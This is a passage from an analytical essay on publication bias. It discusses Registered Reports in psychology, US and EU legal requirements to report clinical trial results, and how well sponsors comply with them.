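The education trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected show a similar pattern. The trials' funders publish the results whatever they are, and the average effect was 0.06 standard deviations. If the results are normally distributed, with the spread implied by the collection's figures, about a quarter of the trials should show a significant benefit. Those trials alone would average 0.23, nearly four times the average for all the trials, and their true effects would average about 0.18. A journal that published only those trials would therefore give head teachers a fair idea of which programmes to try, but would greatly exaggerate the effects that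 educational research usually finds.

The EEF avoids this choice by publishing every report but promoting only its short list, much like a planner who follows the ex post rule and enters everything else in a registry. The charity pays its evaluators and the nudge units employ their researchers, so neither needs publication as a reward. These cases show that a funder can keep a promise to report everything, but they provide little evidence on whether the promise would persuade an unpaid academic to run a trial.

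### Registered Reports

Registered Reports come closer to the commitment in the theory, because publication is the author's main reward. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports they could find in psychology up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The data supported the article's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

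The 96 percent figure can hardly come from honest and complete reporting. The probability that a test succeeds equals its statistical power if the hypothesis is true, and is about 5 percent if the hypothesis is false. To reach 96 percent, psychologists would have to be right about nearly everything they test and run studies that almost never miss a real effect. The economics and psychology replications suggest otherwise.

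It is less clear how much of the gap the advance promise explains. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which people often run because they doubt the original finding, although even among the others only half of the first hypotheses were supported. Researchers also choose the format, and a guarantee of publication is most useful to those who expect a dull result. In the running example, a researcher whose private pilot gave an estimate of 2 has a 22 percent chance of a significant result from the full trial, and one whose pilot gave 0 has an 11 percent chance. If the first submitted her finished paper to an ordinary journal and the second asked for acceptance in advance, the expected rate of significant results would be twice as high in the ordinary format, even if both journals published everything.

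A guarantee might also tempt authors to be careless, since the journal can no longer reject a disappointing paper. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, most clearly on the rigour of their methods, with no clear difference in novelty or creativity. The scores may be higher because careful researchers prefer the format, but the ratings don't support the fear that guaranteed publication produces poor work.

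The participation constraint concerns studies that researchers would never have started without the promise of publication, and neither comparison can identify them. A Registered Report on a topic nobody else had studied might be new research, or a study its author would have run anyway and left unpublished if it failed. A journal could test whether the promise leads to new studies by offering advance acceptance to a random half of suitable proposals and counting how many studies in each half went ahead. The published null results at least show that journals have kept the promise many times when an ordinary editor would have been tempted to reject the paper. Calculating the proportion of promises kept would require a count of all the proposals the journals accepted.

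### Legal duties to report

Some governments require publication by law instead of relying on journals to commit to it. In the United States, an act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The requirement applies whatever the result, so it amounts to a non-selective rule for a channel that takes up none of readers' attention. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that sponsors must report main and secondary outcomes and any harms. The government did not issue rules clearly defining which trials the act covers until 2016, and the first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

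DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, applied the official criteria to all 316,342 trials on the registry as of 16 September 2019 and found 4,209 with results due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9 percent) and at some point for 2,686 (63.8 percent). That left 2,487 trials in breach of the law, including 1,523 with no results. The share posted on time had not improved since July 2018. (Dai and colleagues cite this study but misprint 1,722 as 722.)

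Companies had about three times the odds of universities and hospitals of reporting on time, after allowing for other differences between trials. Sponsors with the most trials had almost twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. The government's own trials had the worst record, with only 31 percent reported on time. Once a trial was overdue, however, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. The usual explanation for suppression, that firms hide bad news, may therefore fit companies' overdue trials better than academics' missing results.

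*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017 at seven universities. Of these, 46 percent had results in the registry and 69 percent had produced a journal article. Results from 58 percent had appeared somewhere within two years, and from 81 percent within five. The reporting law may not have covered many of these trials, but the pattern suggests that researchers put more effort into articles than into registry entries. According to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, academics have no career incentive to publish trials that failed to help patients. If so, a registry entry is currently worth much less than the roughly one quarter of a publication needed in the running example.

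The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but by May 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent eight formal notices and fined nobody. TranspariMED attributes much of this to the drafting of the act, which requires the agency to search each trial's files to establish whether the act covers it. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It announced that results were missing for 29.6 percent of the trials that the law very probably covers. An independent tracker that TranspariMED cites gives 21.5 percent. Both figures are lower than the 36 percent in DeVito and colleagues' data, though the three counts may not define a covered trial in the same way. The agency has since gone further in a few cases. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that it sent notices to Duchesnay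 and Addex in October.

Drug companies seem more likely to complete and publish a study when a regulator is expecting it. After approving a drug, the agency often asks for further research. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (RAPS, 2026), a report from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes an analysis that found companies had completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs concerned and had published the great majority of the results. The agency already knows which of these studies to expect, but it has to find out which other trials are overdue. The analysis covered only research that the agency had asked for or the company had promised it, so it doesn't show how often companies report their other post-approval trials, which the law also requires them to report.

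The European Medicines Agency now publishes quarterly figures on missing clinical trial results. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, reports that a study discussed in May found half of all medicine trials in breach of a new transparency law, and that twenty health groups complained in June. The agency's latest figures show results missing for fewer than 10 percent of the trials that are due. The two figures may differ partly because a trial can break the law by reporting late or incompletely without counting as missing, and partly because regulators have granted sponsors extensions. Bruckner welcomes the agency's decision to report a proportion, because the number of published results alone would not show how many were missing. But regulators do not appear to check what the posted documents contain, and earlier research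 found some that lacked even basic outcome data.
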